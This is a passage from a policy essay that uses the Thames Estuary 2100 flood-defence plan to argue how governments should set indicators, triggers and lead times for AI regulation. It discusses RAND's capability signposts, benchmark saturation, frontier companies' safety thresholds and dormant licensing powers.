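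One threshold in the plan is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. River walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides, and operators close the barrier when a tide threatens to overtop them. As the sea rises, they will have to close it more often, which disrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance. *Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2021) reported that the barrier was nearing its 200th closure after almost 40 years, or about five a year. The agency uses projections of the average height of spring tides to estimate when closures will reach 50 a year. This is better than counting closures, because one unusually stormy or calm winter can obscure the trend.

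The agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, as it explains in *Taking an adaptive approach*. The required heights of the defences stay the same, but the dates can move. Sea level in the estuary rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists these changes:

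| Decision or work | Original plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The downstream deadline hasn't changed, but planning now has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035, even before allowing any time for construction. Similarly, deciding on the barrier in 2040 leaves 30 years to carry out the decision, whereas deciding in 2050 would have left 20, the shortest lead time in GIZ's range. A planner who monitors the threat perfectly can still be late by underestimating how long the work takes.

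*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options for the barrier: improve it, combine it with flood storage, build a new one, or build a new one with locks. The agency originally favoured two of these but has kept all four open, because its review found that the options' costs and benefits had become much closer. Waiting is valuable because in 2040 the agency will know more about the sea.

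AI policymakers have a harder job than the estuary's planners, because the sea rises slowly and no one can hide its level. Even so, the Environment Agency owns just 12 percent of the estuary's flood defences, according to the chair of its advisory group in an agency press release, so other owners also have to act on its warnings. It's too early to call the plan a success, because the most expensive decision is still to come.

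### When to start

To find out when to start preparing a measure, a planner compares its lead time with the warning the indicator gives:

head start needed before the trigger = lead time − warning time

Suppose the licensing law takes 18 months to prepare, and an indicator reaches its trigger nine months before a company can train a dangerous system. If officials wait for the trigger to start preparing the law, it will be nine months late. To finish on time, they would have to start nine months before the trigger. But nobody knows the trigger's date in advance, so they have to start on weaker evidence or start now.

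Starting early may waste effort, because the country may never need the law. If early preparation uses 5 points and averts a loss of 50 when the law is needed, its expected value is 50p − 5, where p is the chance of that need. Starting early is then worthwhile if p exceeds 10 percent. If a late start would still avert half the loss, starting early averts only 25 more points, and p must exceed 20 percent.

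Officials can often risk less by dividing the work into stages. Suppose drafting the law and designing tests takes nine months and costs 1 point, and hiring inspectors takes another nine months and costs 4. Officials can finish the first stage, then wait for the trigger before starting the second. If the trigger never gives a false alarm, the expected value of starting the first stage is 50p − 4p − 1, which is positive when p is above about 2 percent.

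Noticing and deciding also use up warning time. If the indicator's readings reach officials three months late and ministers spend two more debating what to do, only four of the nine months remain. The work then has to start 14 months before the trigger.

Dewar and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide which actions can wait. Planners ask whether they will get a warning that an assumption is failing, and whether it will leave enough time to act. If they expect no warning, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the assumption fails. If not, they should consider acting now.

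Dewar's book describes a warning that came too late. In late 2000, a manufacturer learned that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so.

### RAND's triggers for AI

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise any plan based on long timelines if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

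Outside testers could observe the first signpost if companies give them access to new models before release. They would also need to agree on a success rate and on whether to use test projects or real ones. The choice of projects matters because Ramez Naam found that AI did far worse on real work than benchmarks suggest.

This trigger may also come too late. Suppose a government wants its licensing law in force before AI can do a month-long software project, or about 160 hours of human work, and the length of project AI can do doubles every four months. If the law takes eighteen months, or four and a half doublings, work on it has to start when AI can do projects of about seven hours. By February 2026, METR's estimate for leading systems had already reached 12 hours, at a 50 percent success rate. If "multiweek" means two weeks, or 80 hours, RAND's trigger gives only four months' notice. When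 AI improves more slowly, the trigger can be set at a higher capability and still give the same notice. With a doubling time of seven months, work on the law could wait until AI could do 27-hour projects.

The second trigger is harder to observe. "Half of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the useful ideas. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to track automation, but note that they may be reluctant to share the results. Outsiders can investigate if a company lets them in, as METR did at Anthropic, but that is slow and much of the evidence may stay secret. By the time AI does half the research, it may already have been speeding up progress for months. Setting the trigger at a lower share, such as a fifth, would give governments more time but increase the risk of a false alarm.

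Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They observe that AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. They see this partly as a sign that thresholds are hard to choose in advance. But unless governments had committed in advance to respond to those milestones, their inaction is weak evidence against making such commitments. A sensible compromise is to make a modest step automatic, such as publishing a draft bill within a month, and leave larger steps to ministers.

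An indicator can also stop working before it reaches the trigger. When MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, the AI model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to human experts. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues' report shows how quickly this happens. One chapter describes leading models as well below expert level on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, while another reports that one of them scored roughly 85 percent. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and others that developers can't see. A government should also choose each indicator's replacement while the old one still works.

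### Triggers inside companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have their own triggers, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they will tighten their safeguards. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that these triggers remain internal and treat each type of hazard separately, that the published thresholds differ between developers, and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a company has crossed one. A government that uses them as signposts therefore relies on each company to report dangerous abilities in its own product.

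A company may also weaken its response when a trigger becomes inconvenient. Mengesha's example is Anthropic, which has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, so reaching the same threshold no longer guarantees the same protection.

One argument for this clause is that a company's restraint may achieve little if a rival already offers an equally dangerous system. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. Mengesha approves of how openly the clause states its conditions, but calls it a relaxation of commitments. A government should treat any use of the clause as a signpost, because it would mean that at least two companies had dangerous systems without the intended safeguards.

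The Environment Agency handled revisions to its Thames plan better. It published its evidence with the new deadlines, and it only moved deadlines earlier. AI companies could likewise publish their reasons for changing a trigger, and keep the old response in force until an outside body has reviewed the change.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials could then check whether one organisation's plan depends on help that another does not intend to give. Those who failed to act as planned could forfeit a bond. Companies would probably resist, because fixed triggers limit their managers' discretion. Badly chosen triggers would also do damage, since false alarms create pressure to relax standards and missed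 warnings let harm build up.

### Preparing before the trigger

Rapid AI progress can remove an option faster than a government can use it. Officials can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or negotiate a pause before superintelligence once a company has built it. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

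The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that governments can't improvise much either. In the vast majority of cases, the team judged that a government couldn't use a capability in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. The problem was worst in scenarios where people lost control of AI or a small group used it to gain power, while existing institutions could improvise more in biological attacks and cyberattacks. The ratings are tentative, but it would be surprising if a government could find the legal powers and engineers to shut down an unfamiliar AI system in a weekend.

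Governments should therefore start now on measures that take longer to prepare than any warning is likely to allow and that cost little to keep ready. Independent testing and monitoring, which most of the scenario exercises recommend, come first because they give earlier warning for everything else. Work on tests for deception and devices for verifying a treaty should also start early, because nobody knows how long the research will take.

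Other measures can be prepared before they are used. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for signs of job losses before adjusting labour policies, but say the systems for unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. A parliament could likewise pass the licensing law now but leave its main powers dormant. If the regulator already had its staff and tests, activating them might take weeks instead of 18 months.

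A government could activate dormant powers on a pretext and never give them up. The law should therefore specify the evidence needed to activate them, require an independent body to confirm that evidence, and end the powers after a year unless parliament votes to renew them.
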